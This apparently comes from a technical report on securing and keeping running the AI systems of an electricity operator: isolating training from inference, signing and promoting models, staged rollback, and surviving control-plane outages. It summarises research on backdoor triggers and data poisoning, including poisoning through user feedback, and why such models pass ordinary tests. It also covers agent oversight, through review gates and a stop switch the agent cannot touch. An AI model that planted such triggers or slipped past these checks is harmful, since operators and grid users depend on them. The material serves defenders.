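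The GuardedAct experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests the benefits and drawbacks the operator could expect if it later lets the inference agent carry out repairs. With simulation and human review, service recovered in 87.4 percent of trials, compared with 64 percent when the model's repairs ran directly. People had to review 35 percent of the actions, and each simulation took about eight seconds. A stricter setting reduced the harm rate to below 2 percent, but people had to review 80 percent of the actions and the recovery rate fell to 65 percent.

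GuardedAct decides which actions need review by calculating how safely it could reverse each one:

C = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the action's estimated blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration, and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily that type of action can be undone. At the default setting, an action runs without review if C is at least 0.6. A restart has an r of 0.10, so it runs without review only if its blast radius is at most 44 percent of the largest. Restoring an old configuration has an r of 0.90, so C can't fall below 0.9, and the action never needs review however many services it affects.

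Restoring an old configuration after a break-in could be dangerous, because it may contain a stolen password or a permission that staff have since removed. The operator should keep passwords, access rules and security settings out of the agent's reach whatever the score.

A human reviewer can also be misled. In March 2026 Amazon described an incident at its online store in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Reviewers should check the live system as well as the agent's explanation. ASD (2026), published in July, also recommends having a way to interrupt or halt agents. The operator's stop switch suspends the agent's identity, and the agent has no rights over that switch or its own logs.

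### More accounts, more mistakes

The four administrators now have twelve everyday accounts instead of four, and they maintain two directories, two secret stores and two pipelines, each of which needs updates and can be misconfigured. Mar-Elia, who works for the identity security company Semperis, doubts companies that hesitated over simple administrator tiers will manage Microsoft's more complicated scheme. NCSC makes the related argument that placing two firewalls in a row to do the same job almost always adds cost and complexity for little or no benefit, and that one well-maintained firewall is better than two neglected ones.

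The operator's two directories don't do the same job, because each protects a different cluster. But neglect could still cancel the benefit. Suppose the clusters are separate but share their administration, which has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year, and one in ten training break-ins reaches inference through an administrator's account. With the earlier guesses for everything else, the results are these:

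| Administration | Expected loss per year, in units | Chance of losing both environments |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, 1% chance of a breach | 1.20 | 2.3% |
| Separate, 1% chance on each side | 1.01 | 0.4% |
| Separate, 2% chance on each side because of mistakes | 1.22 | 0.6% |

If the extra work doubles each side's chance of a breach, separate administration no longer reduces the average loss. Losing both environments in one year is still about a quarter as likely as with shared administration. Separate administration is therefore worth some additional mistakes to a company that mainly fears losing everything at once, but not to one that cares only about average loss.

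To reduce mistakes, the operator builds both environments from the same written templates. A bad template could then damage both, so administrators apply each change to training first and wait a week before applying it to inference. They make an exception for urgent security fixes.

Approvals can also slow the response to an attack. The intruder at Hugging Face went from one machine to two clusters in less than three hours, so defenders can't spend an hour looking for a second person to approve their response. At the operator, anyone on call can disconnect a server, suspend an account or stop an agent without approval. An intruder could abuse this to shut down the models, but the control room can manage without them for an afternoon.

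A company with only one or two administrators probably can't maintain all of this. It can still create separate accounts for inference and make sure they can't delete the backups. It can also replace any token that works in both environments, starting with those that AI agents use or could find. These steps don't require new servers, and a second directory can wait until the company has enough people to maintain it.

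## Moving models and data between training and inference

The electricity operator's two clusters now have separate servers and credentials, but they still have to exchange files. Each week the training environment produces new versions of the three models, which have to be copied to the inference environment. Measurements and engineers' corrections have to go the other way so that the next versions can be trained on new data.

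The operator's first map showed that a researcher's account could reach the live fault detector through the exchange of models and data between training and inference. Separating the clusters hasn't closed that route, so promotion, the approved transfer of a model from training to inference, needs its own controls.

### Why the inference side should fetch

The simplest method is for the retraining job to copy its weights directly to the inference servers. The job then needs a credential that can write to those servers, and the servers have to accept connections from the training network. An intruder in the training network gets both the credential and the connection, and can choose when a new model goes live.

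The operator puts a model registry between the training and inference clusters. The registry stores finished models with their versions and approvals. The training cluster can only add files to an intake area, and the inference cluster can only read approved versions. Each cluster opens its own connection to the registry, which never opens one to either cluster. An intruder in the training cluster can still submit a bad model but can't install it or overwrite an approved one.

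The registry is neutral only if neither side runs it, so the operator puts it under the administrator of the backup system, who has no rights in either cluster. Both clusters still depend on the registry, so someone who takes it over can withhold models or offer the wrong ones, though signatures prevent them from altering a model unnoticed.

Having the inference side fetch its own files protects little if a shared system decides what it fetches. JFrog's *Control and Data Planes* describes a commercial product in which the serving side pulls a specific version from a registry after the control plane confirms that the version passed its checks. The same control plane also starts the builds, and anyone who controlled it could probably order the serving side to use an unsuitable version. At the operator, the order to change versions comes from the inference environment's own code repository.

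### Export and origin record

Loading a model can run code. Many researchers save models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file contains instructions that the loading program follows, and these can call almost any function on the machine. The newer safetensors format stores only the values of the weights.

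Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular repositories, but it covered only those created between July 2025 and June 2026.

Scanning pickle files for malicious code is imperfect. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in one of Qin and colleagues' tests. Their own scanner wrongly flagged only 0.7 percent of harmless models and missed none of the 92 malicious ones. A company that trains its own models can avoid the problem by configuring its registry to reject pickle files. Researchers who start from someone else's pickle file convert it to another format inside the training environment, so that any hidden code runs separately from the live models.

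Some models also need their own program code. The operator puts that code through the inference side's repository and review, as it does with any other program.

Many companies compress a model before they run it, for example from 16 bits per weight to about four. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that a signature on the original weights doesn't cover the compressed file. They examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how the file was made for an outsider to repeat the compression and compare the results. In a trial on four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly after adding two missing details (a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision chosen for each part). The operator compresses each model before testing it, signs the compressed file and records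 these details so that someone else can repeat the step.

The origin record lists what went into the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes including the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the main training settings, the type of accelerator and a digest of the finished file. Such lists are commonly written as a bill of materials, which has no cryptographic check of its own, according to Sharif's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The operator therefore signs the record together with the weights.

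A training record written by the researcher's own job is weak evidence after a break-in, because whoever controls the job can write anything in it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which the training platform observes the run and signs the record itself. Users can't run their own code on the platform, since they could then falsify the record. Most researchers would find this restriction intolerable, because it rules out custom scripts and new frameworks. The operator's researchers experiment freely on most of the training servers, but the weekly release run uses a fixed procedure on servers where they can't change the code without review.

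### What a signature proves

To sign a model, a program computes a digest of every file, puts the digests in a list and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the digests. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signed list for the whole model, because a model usually consists of several files and separate signatures could become inconsistent. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announces a free tool for signing models of any format and size.

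The operator signs each model twice, once at the end of the release run and once at approval. If it signed only at approval, an insider could change the model between training and approval without leaving evidence. The two private keys stay in separate hardware security modules. The inference servers hold only the public keys, which can check signatures but not create them.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. Its value depends on the kind of attack:

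| Attack | Does checking the signature stop it? |
|---|---|
| Altering a file in the registry or on the way | Yes |
| Deleting the signature | Only if servers refuse unsigned models |
| Substituting an older version or a different signed model | Only if the server also checks the model's name and version |
| Signing a bad model with a stolen key | No, until servers stop trusting the key |
| Poisoning the model before anyone signs it | No |

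Kliukovkin (2026) writes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that a signature establishes "provenance, not intent". The case in the last row of the table is the most serious for the operator, because training is the easiest part to break into.

Poisoning a model may take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. Without the trigger the models wrote normally, so ordinary tests would have missed the problem.

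The figure of 250 applies to one simple attack on language models and may be very different for a fault detector. But the number hardly changed even when the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, so a company can't assume that a large dataset will dilute a few bad examples.

### Quarantine, approval and delivery

A new model first goes from the registry's intake area to a quarantine server, which has no internet access and no credentials for either cluster. The operator uses one of its four-accelerator training servers for this, which reduces training capacity by 96 accelerator-hours a day.

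Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that allows an artifact, blocks it or holds it for human review. The gate checks the artifact's format, signatures and origin record, and scans it for malicious code. They haven't published results yet, and they acknowledge that such checks can't reliably find a subtle backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off).

The operator therefore also tests what each model does. The fault detector has to find last year's recorded faults. Staff score each substation separately because, in a network of 200 substations with similar numbers of faults, a detector that ignores one loses only half a percent of its overall score. Researchers never see the test cases, because an intruder in the training system could use them to build a model that passes. These tests would catch a detector that always ignores one substation, but probably not one that ignores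 it only after an unusual sequence of measurements.

An engineer who uses the model in the control room and did not help train it then compares its results with those of the current version. The engineer's approval lists the model, version and digest.

The inference side has to check the model as it arrives. A rule that inspects a pod's description before the pod starts may have access only to the model's address, and the file at that address can change before the download. Kliukovkin, who has proposed that KServe check models during delivery, found that computing the digest while the file downloads adds less than 0.1 percent to the time. Reading the file again afterwards added 53 percent for a 140 GB model. The server must refuse to start if the checking program crashes or the signature is missing, since an attacker who controls the storage can delete it.

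Because of this strictness, someone who controls the registry can stop new model servers from starting. So the inference side keeps its own copies of the current and previous model versions and checks their signatures again before loading them.

Copying the weights takes up little of the time needed to promote a model. If the assistant has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, its weights take up 140 GB. A gateway running at 10 gigabits a second moves 1.25 GB a second, so the weights cross in 112 seconds. With a gateway ten times slower, the two copies (into the registry and out of it) would take about 34 minutes longer. The disks may be slower than the network. Kliukovkin's download of 140 GB took about 39 minutes on a machine whose disk was limited to 125 mebibytes a second. But if the tests take eight hours and the engineer looks at the results the next morning, promotion takes about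 a day in all of these cases.

The inference side also uses its own copy of the assistant's weights to reload the eight servers it lends to training, which come back wiped every morning. Eight downloads through the gateway would take 15 minutes, whereas loading the local copy doesn't use the gateway.

### Data on the way back

Operating data goes through a separate exchange store. The inference side adds files to the store and the training side fetches them, and neither side has a credential for the other. A file could take over the program that reads it, as happened at Hugging Face, so the operator uses plain tables, and the training side opens them in a program that has no credentials or network access.

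Data copied from inference to training may contain secrets, such as passwords that engineers paste into questions, or tokens and details of the network's weak points in logs. Training is easier to break into than inference, so copying live logs there would make these secrets easier to steal. A model can also memorise something from one person's question and repeat it to another, and Guo and Tomlinson note that it is difficult to prove this hasn't happened. Allowing only listed fields to leave inference is safer than searching the data for known kinds of secret, because a search misses the kinds nobody thought of.

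The other danger is poisoned examples, which an attacker can supply without breaking in. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that when a model learns from user feedback, a single ordinary user with only prompts and up or down votes could make it repeat false facts or write insecure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Their main tests used a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

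Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the data. The operator therefore limits how many examples one person can contribute. If each engineer's account can supply five verdicts on fault alarms a week, and retraining uses the last eight weeks of verdicts, a stolen account can add at most 40 verdicts to a retraining run. Nobody has established a safe number, and the limit discards useful work. If an engineer reviews 50 alarms a week, only a tenth of those verdicts can be used.

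A delay gives staff time to discover an attack and delete the data before a model learns from it. The operator holds feedback for four weeks. The demand forecast needs new measurements sooner than that, so the operator holds them only briefly and checks them more strictly. One check is that the power entering a substation matches the power leaving it, apart from small losses.

| Data | Filter | Delay |
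|---|---|---|
| Measurements from lines and transformers | Listed numeric fields only, checked against physical limits and one another | 1 day |
| Verdicts on fault alarms | Fixed choices without free text, five per person a week | 4 weeks |
| Questions to the assistant | Automatic removal of names and passwords, then a person selects which to use | 4 weeks |
| Server logs | Never sent to training | None |

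The inference side filters out secrets before anything leaves. Both sides check for poisoned data, so an intruder can't switch off all of those checks just by controlling the inference side's.

If bad data gets through anyway, the origin records show which model versions were trained on it. Staff shouldn't count on further training with clean data to repair a model, because in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments such training weakened a backdoor only slowly. It is safer to go back to a version from before the bad data and retrain from there.

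### Models that learn continuously

Some models need new data more often than once a week. Guo and Tomlinson mention fraud detection and recommendation systems, which may update as each new piece of data arrives. A request from outside can then change the live model within minutes, and no boundary can fully separate training from inference. People also can't approve every change. A model that updates every five minutes changes 288 times a day, and spending ten minutes reviewing each change would take 48 hours of work a day.

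The designer can still limit how much of the model learns continuously. Suppose the operator wants its demand forecast to react to the last hour's errors. It can keep promoting the main model every week and add a small correction that learns continuously but can change the forecast by at most 2 percent in either direction. Someone who feeds in false measurements can then distort the forecast by no more than that. The program that applies the correction enforces the limit, which the learning program can't change.

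If a larger part of the model must learn continuously, automatic tests replace the engineer's approval. They should compare each update with the last version a person approved. If they compared it only with the previous update, 20 changes of half a percent could each pass and together shift the results by about 10 percent. Staff also need a way to stop the learning while the last approved version keeps running.

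Guo and Tomlinson want records that trace data from its arrival to its influence on the weights. For a model that learns continuously, this means logging every step automatically, because an occasional audit covers only one moment.

### Staged release and rollback

A small, automatically generated file that changes every few minutes can do as much damage as a new model. Cloudflare, which routes and protects website traffic, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the features, or traits of a request, that it should consider. In its report on the outage of 18 November 2025, Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database query generated this file every five minutes and the company sent it to every machine in its network. Cloudflare updated the file this fast because attackers change their tactics quickly.

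At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query began to return duplicate entries, and the file grew beyond the software's limit of 200 features, though the model normally used only about 60. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it read the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real visitors.

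The database change was reaching its machines gradually, so some files were good and others bad. The network recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. They stopped the faulty files at 14:24 and had replaced them everywhere with an earlier file by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The last services recovered at 17:06.

A signature wouldn't have helped, because the file came from the right system and nobody had tampered with it. Machines could have checked its size and kept the old file when the new one failed the check. One of the company's first remedies was to check the files it generated as strictly as files from users.

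Cloudflare has since built a system that releases such files gradually, watches for errors and automatically returns to the earlier version. If a machine can't read a new file, it keeps the old one. New versions of the system that runs customers' own programs go to non-paying customers first. Cloudflare expects the same mistake would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Gradual release needn't be slow, as the company started more than 50 releases of that system in seven days.

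The electricity operator puts a new version of the assistant on one server for a day before installing it on the others. A crash or a sudden rise in errors would show up within minutes, and staff would probably notice many bad answers the same day.

The fault detector needs longer, because faults are rare. The new version runs beside the current one, and staff compare the two, but the control room sees only the current version's alarms. Suppose 20 faults occur each week, and the new version misses one in ten that the current version catches. The chance that a week's comparison reveals no misses is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. After two weeks it is 1.5 percent. The operator therefore waits two weeks, so the live detector is always at least two weeks behind the newest version.

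Rollback should take seconds or minutes, so the previous version has to already be on the inference servers. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server with a 140 GB model stored locally as a container image was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with about 40 minutes when it had to download the model again. Those times exclude loading a large model into accelerators, which would add to both.

Servers must refuse old model versions because an attacker could use one to bring back a known weakness, but rollback requires loading an old version. The operator's approval list therefore contains the current version and the one before it, so staff can switch between them immediately. If both were trained on the same bad data, staff fetch an older version from the backups, and an engineer has to approve it again before any server will load it.

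## Keeping inference running when the control plane fails

The electricity operator's inference servers now keep their own copies of the current and previous models, but they still depend on the inference cluster's control plane for new credentials and the addresses of other services. A model server normally keeps answering if the API server crashes, but at OpenAI in December 2024, the failure of the API servers degraded or stopped all of the company's services.

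### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI ran hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, according to its *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). On 11 December, its engineers installed a new telemetry service to collect more measurements from the clusters' control planes. The service's settings made every machine send requests to the API servers, and each request took more work in a larger cluster, so the total load grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. A cluster with 100 times as many machines as a test cluster would face about 10,000 times the load.

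The engineers had tried the service in a test cluster the day before and seen no problem. They had checked how much processor time and memory it would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

The deployment pipeline installed the service in all clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 pm Pacific time, and the control planes of most large clusters failed. Programs there could no longer look up one another's addresses, because name lookup depended on the control plane. But each machine had cached recent answers, which expired over about 20 minutes, so most users noticed nothing while the installation continued. Once the caches were empty, the load on the name servers multiplied, adding to the load on the control plane.

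Alarms went off at 3:13, and by 3:16, when users began to have problems, the engineers knew the cause. They only had to remove the telemetry service, but the API servers were too busy to accept the command. The engineers worked in parallel to shrink the clusters, block network access to the administrative interfaces, and add API server capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36. Others took longer because many programs were downloading files at the same time. The last recovered at 7:38, 4 hours and 22 minutes after users began to have problems.

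*Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) explains that a Kubernetes name server needs the API server when it starts, but can then answer from memory. A common installation tool puts the name servers on the control-plane machines, so restarting those machines stops name lookup too. Mauskop reports that the hosting company Render made this mistake in 2022 and then moved its name servers to the worker machines. When telemetry overloaded several of Render's control planes in May 2024, programs already running kept working. Mauskop suspects from OpenAI's report that its name servers were also on the control-plane machines.

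### The Google and AWS outages

On 12 June 2025 Google's systems copied a quota rule with blank fields to every region within seconds. Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are authorised and within quota, crashed on the blank fields each time it restarted. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), customers' existing virtual machines were unaffected. But requests to many other services failed because they had to pass Service Control's checks. Google's service for running AI models took about seven and a half hours to recover fully.

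Cloudflare's AI service failed the same day. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that every inference request failed for 2 hours and 28 minutes. The service got its routing and configuration from a central store, part of which ran on another cloud provider. Hartman and Desai don't name the provider, but the outage began within minutes of Google's.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage that similarly affected new machines but not running ones. Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and left DynamoDB, a major database service, with an empty address record. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones for 14 hours because the system that manages the physical servers depended on DynamoDB.

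Amazon's data warehouse service, Redshift, took even longer to recover. The credentials of some of its machines expired during the outage, so automation tried to replace the machines, but new ones couldn't start. AWS restored the last of the affected clusters more than 28 hours after the outage began.

Running servers must keep working when the control plane fails. Engineers at Amazon call this static stability (Amazon Builders' Library, *Static stability using Availability Zones*). For inference, servers must handle every request without an answer from the control plane, and nothing they already hold may expire too soon.

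OpenAI came close to following this rule during an outage on 21 July 2026. Its identity database restarted twice, and some people couldn't log in for 22 minutes and then for another 10. OpenAI (2026) reports that people already signed in could keep using ChatGPT and that the outage didn't directly affect model inference.

Servers that can run without the control plane are still vulnerable to harmful commands from one that is working. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on 4 March 2026 in which a safety mechanism had paused some scheduling while other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many inference engines out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

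### How long a server can survive alone

An engineer can estimate how long a server will run without its control plane by listing everything the server has to renew and taking the shortest lifetime. The list should cover addresses, tokens, certificates, passwords that change automatically, and software licences that have to be checked with a licence server. It should also include users' logins, because users who can't sign in can't use the assistant even if it is still running.

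The operator's cached names expire after 5 minutes, its tokens after 1 hour and its certificates after 24 hours. The servers can therefore work normally without the control plane for at most 5 minutes. After that, the programs don't crash, but the fault detector can no longer find the database that supplies its measurements.

A credential may have less than its full lifetime left when the control plane fails, because the failure may come just before a renewal. The kubelet renews a token after 80 percent of its lifetime, so a one-hour token may have only 12 minutes left. If the operator's certificates follow the same rule, a 24-hour certificate may have only 4 hours and 48 minutes left. The guaranteed time is the lifetime minus the interval between renewals.

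The easiest change is to let the name cache return old answers when the name server doesn't respond. This is fairly safe because Kubernetes can't move programs to other machines while its control plane is down, so most old addresses remain correct. Inference can then keep running until the one-hour token expires.

With the 80 percent rule, a token would have to last almost 22 hours to guarantee 4 hours and 22 minutes. If a small program requests a new token every hour instead, a token lifetime of 5 hours and 22 minutes gives the same guarantee. The operator rounds this up to 6 hours.

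| Changes, each added to those above | Longest survival | Guaranteed survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | None |
| Name cache keeps old answers | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Tokens last 6 hours, with a new one every hour | 6 hours | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| Tokens last 8 hours, and certificates are renewed after 12 | 8 hours | 7 hours |

The third row covers a repeat of the OpenAI outage with 26 minutes to spare. Only the fourth row covers a longer outage like the one on 23 July 2026, when a maintenance fault at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's services for 6 hours and 42 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

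These figures assume that the service receiving a token can check its signature with a saved public key. If the database instead has to validate each token through the API server, the fault detector loses its measurements as soon as that server fails, whatever the token's lifetime.

With one method of connecting a company's own servers to an AWS control plane, the servers' credentials last one hour and nobody can extend them, according to AWS's *Host credentials through network disconnections*. Losing the connection doesn't necessarily stop the models, because pods already running on a disconnected machine continue to run, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*. But programs that use their own AWS credentials can't renew them during a disconnection either, so AWS recommends that anything that must stay up shouldn't depend on services in its cloud regions.

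The longer servers can run without the control plane, the longer its faults can go unnoticed. At OpenAI, cached addresses hid a fault for twenty minutes, which was long enough for the faulty installation to spread to every cluster. If the operator's servers can last almost five hours, its control room staff may not notice a fault for that long. The control plane therefore needs its own alarm, and administrators should check its health, as well as the models', before they continue a staged release.

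### The conflict with short-lived credentials

Security engineers want credentials to expire quickly so that stolen ones soon become useless. A thief who copies the operator's original one-hour token at a random moment can use it for another 36 minutes on average. With a six-hour token renewed every hour, the average is 5 hours and 30 minutes, about nine times as long.

The increase matters most when a thief copies a token and uses it elsewhere. It matters less if the thief is still inside the server, because they can read each new token as it arrives. The operator's database therefore accepts the long-lived tokens only from addresses in the inference network, and the tokens let a model server read only the data it needs. Administrators' credentials and tokens that can change the cluster keep their short lifetimes. The operator also turns off the default token for the API server, which its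 model servers don't need.

Another solution is to cancel stolen credentials instead of waiting for them to expire. *Cascadia* (Parij, Paudel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running language models on a group of office computers. Any computer can receive a request, choose where to run it and run the model, so requests don't need a central scheduler. A certificate authority admits new computers but takes no part in answering requests. Notice of a cancelled certificate reached the whole group in 18 to 20 seconds. The main performance tests used only three or four computers, so a large fleet might take longer. Unlike expiry, cancellation also depends on someone noticing the theft.

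A company could also accept expired tokens whenever their issuer is unreachable, but that would give an intruder with an old token a reason to attack the issuer. Cloudflare had to make a similar compromise during its June 2025 outage. Hartman and Desai report that staff switched off a check in its bot-detection system so that visitors could get through, which also allowed the same proof of being human to be reused. Its login service instead refused everyone whose identity it couldn't confirm, so all identity-based logins failed.

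If a Cloudflare service has no earlier working configuration to fall back on, it now either continues without the check or stops, whichever does less harm. For the operator, a missing usage limit shouldn't stop the assistant, but a model without a valid signature still mustn't load.

### Local copies and spare capacity

If a model server crashes while the control plane is down, the kubelet can restart it from the files on its machine. This works only if the weights and the program are both stored there and the settings don't require a check with the container registry before each start. If the whole machine restarts, the kubelet normally has to get its list of pods from the API server, so the machine stays idle until the control plane returns.

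Spare servers therefore have to be running before the control plane fails. If each of the operator's 15 inference servers fails twice a year, the chance that at least one fails during a given five-hour control plane outage is about 1.7 percent. One spare is enough to cover a single server failure, but not a power cut or a bad update that restarts many servers together.

To survive the loss of a whole group of servers, a company needs enough extra machines for the remaining groups to carry the full load. AWS's *Zonal services* gives the example of a service that needs six machines and runs nine, three in each of three locations, so that six are left if one location fails. This costs 50 percent more than running six. The extra cost would be 100 percent with two locations and 25 percent with five.

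Moving traffic away from a failure can spread the problem if the remaining systems lack spare capacity. On 20 October 2026, a power failure shut down one of Google's three London zones. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the redirected work filled the other two and that some customers couldn't move their programs there. Control planes serving the whole region also kept waiting for responses from the failed zone. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI lost one copy of an identity database, and the remaining copies in that region couldn't handle the load. Automation didn't redirect enough traffic, so engineers moved traffic to other regions by hand, according to OpenAI (2026).

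### Several small serving groups

A company can divide its inference servers into groups that run the same models but have separate control planes, name servers and secrets. A gateway sends requests to whichever groups are working. If ten equal groups share the traffic and one fails, the gateway has to send a tenth of the requests to the other nine.

The groups must also receive changes at different times. OpenAI had hundreds of clusters in December 2024, but one change reached all of them within 29 minutes. The relative size of the groups matters too. On 12 February 2026 a faulty installation broke only some of OpenAI's clusters, but OpenAI (2026) reports that those clusters were handling most of ChatGPT's traffic. Successful requests fell by about 35 percent at the peak of the incident.

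Baseten, which runs models for customers, describes a less complete separation in *Control plane vs workload plane in model serving infrastructure*. A single Kubernetes cluster is the control plane. It builds the packaged model servers, sends them to other clusters, spreads load among those clusters, collects measurements and runs the website where customers manage their models. The other clusters, called workload planes, run the models on their accelerators. Each caches packaged programs locally and sets how many copies of a model to run, within the control plane's limits.

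Baseten's control cluster never handles inference requests or responses, which gives an attacker fewer ways into it. If it fails, a workload plane should still be able to answer requests and scale with demand, though nobody can deploy a new model and work may be distributed less well between clusters. Baseten doesn't report testing this. In June 2026, the control-plane interfaces of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI requests, returned errors for about an hour without affecting the gateway, according to the company's *Control Plane APIs failing with intermittent 500 errors* (2026).

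Baseten's division limits outages more than break-ins, because someone who controls the control cluster can send a program to every workload plane. The division also has to be kept in practice. In July 2025 a faulty change reached an OpenAI control cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some production models. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes errors in one model for about 20 minutes and in ChatGPT search for about 35. OpenAI then began moving all production inference to the production control cluster.

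The electricity operator is too small to run several full groups, since each would need three control-plane servers. Instead, it buys one standalone server with a single accelerator to run second copies of the fault detector and the demand forecast. The server isn't part of any cluster, and its operating system starts the models from the local disk. It reads measurements from fixed addresses, using a one-year certificate that allows only this. At 2 euros per accelerator-hour, the accelerator costs about 17,500 euros a year. Administrators update the server by hand a week after the cluster, so a bad release can't reach both at once.

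### Getting the control plane back

OpenAI's engineers had valid credentials but couldn't use them because the API servers were overloaded. The operator's emergency accounts would have failed for the same reason. The operator therefore configures Kubernetes to sort requests into queues, reserve some capacity for administrators and give monitoring programs a low priority. Administrators can also log in to each machine directly and stop a program there without using the API server.

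Emergency tools often depend on the system they are supposed to repair. Cloudflare's emergency switch for disconnecting its customers' security software depended on the central store that had failed. Google couldn't post its first notice for about an hour because its status page was down too. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to log in to 18 important services. When a cluster loses contact with AWS, the normal login stops working, but administrators can still get in with certificates they downloaded beforehand. The operator keeps its recovery instructions on paper and on the administrators' workstations.

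Restarting everything together can cause another failure. In Google's largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Programs should wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. Storing weights locally also helps, because the servers don't all have to download them.

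### Disconnecting on purpose

If inference can run without its control plane, defenders can disconnect the control plane during an attack. Otherwise, they would have to either leave the models open to an intruder or shut them down.

If the intruder is in the training environment or the office network, the operator's staff close the inference environment's connections to the rest of the company, including those to the model registry, the exchange store and the lending service. They leave open only the control room's route to the models and, unless they suspect the log store is compromised, the outgoing log connection. The inference cluster has its own control plane, directory and certificate authority, so it can run like this for weeks, though without new models.

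If the intruder controls the inference cluster's own control plane, staff also cut the connection between its API servers and the model servers. The intruder can then no longer swap or delete a model through the cluster, but the model servers are guaranteed to keep running for only 4 hours and 48 minutes. Staff disconnect the BMC network too, because the intruder might otherwise use it to restart the servers.

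The network switches have to enforce these cuts, because an intruder with administrator rights could remove a rule inside the cluster. The operator prepares the switch settings in advance, because writing them during an attack could take too long. Anyone on call can activate the settings without approval, but reconnecting needs the shift leader's approval.

Disconnecting a model server doesn't remove anything the intruder has already put on it. Rebuilding a control plane safely may also take longer than the servers can keep running without one. The standalone server gives staff more time, as long as the intruder hasn't reached it. When that time runs out, the control room works without the models.

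Reconnecting is also risky, in a way similar to the sudden release of queued changes at OpenAI in March 2026. While the servers are cut off, Kubernetes may mark them as failed and mark their pods for deletion. The kubelets can't delete the pods until the connection returns, and then they may stop many healthy model servers at once. The operator therefore sets its pods to tolerate a long disconnection. Before reconnecting, staff pause all automation and compare the control plane's pending changes with what is running. They then reconnect one server at a time. If the intruder had controlled the old control plane, they reconnect the servers only to a rebuilt one.

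## Designs for industrial control and for the most heavily protected models

The electricity operator can cut off its models during an attack because they only advise, and the control room can run the grid without them. If a model could operate switches itself, the operator's design would be too weak, because a corrupted model or a stolen credential might cause a blackout. The design would also be too weak to protect a model that a foreign intelligence service is determined to steal. Both situations need fewer connections and more physical barriers.

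### Levels, zones and conduits

Industrial engineers usually describe a company's networks with the Purdue model, which dates from the 1990s and arranges equipment by its distance from the physical process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, gives examples of AI at each level. Applied to an electricity network, the levels look like this:

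| Level | Equipment | Example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and circuit breakers | None, but the sensors supply training data |
| 1 | Controllers and protective relays in substations | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Systems that supervise one substation | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Control room systems and the historian, a database of past measurements | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
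| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and analysis of exported data |

Most companies put a buffer zone, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), between levels 3 and 4. Its servers pass data between the two sides, so no office computer connects directly to a control system.

Two devices on the same level can need very different protection. Engineers who follow IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, therefore divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements. For example, the relay that disconnects an overloaded transformer and the controller that regulates its voltage are both on level 1, but they can be in different zones. Each connection between zones belongs to a conduit, which has its own rules about what may pass. Engineers also give each zone a target security level, from 1 for protection against casual or accidental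 misuse to 4 for protection against skilled attackers with large resources.

A conduit is an arrow that the engineers have decided to keep on the operator's map of its AI system. They must record why it exists and what may travel along it.

### Where the three models belong

The fault detector performs functions of levels 2 and 3 because it checks live measurements for faults and alerts staff. The demand forecast supports control room decisions on level 3. The assistant belongs on level 4, where companies typically use language models.

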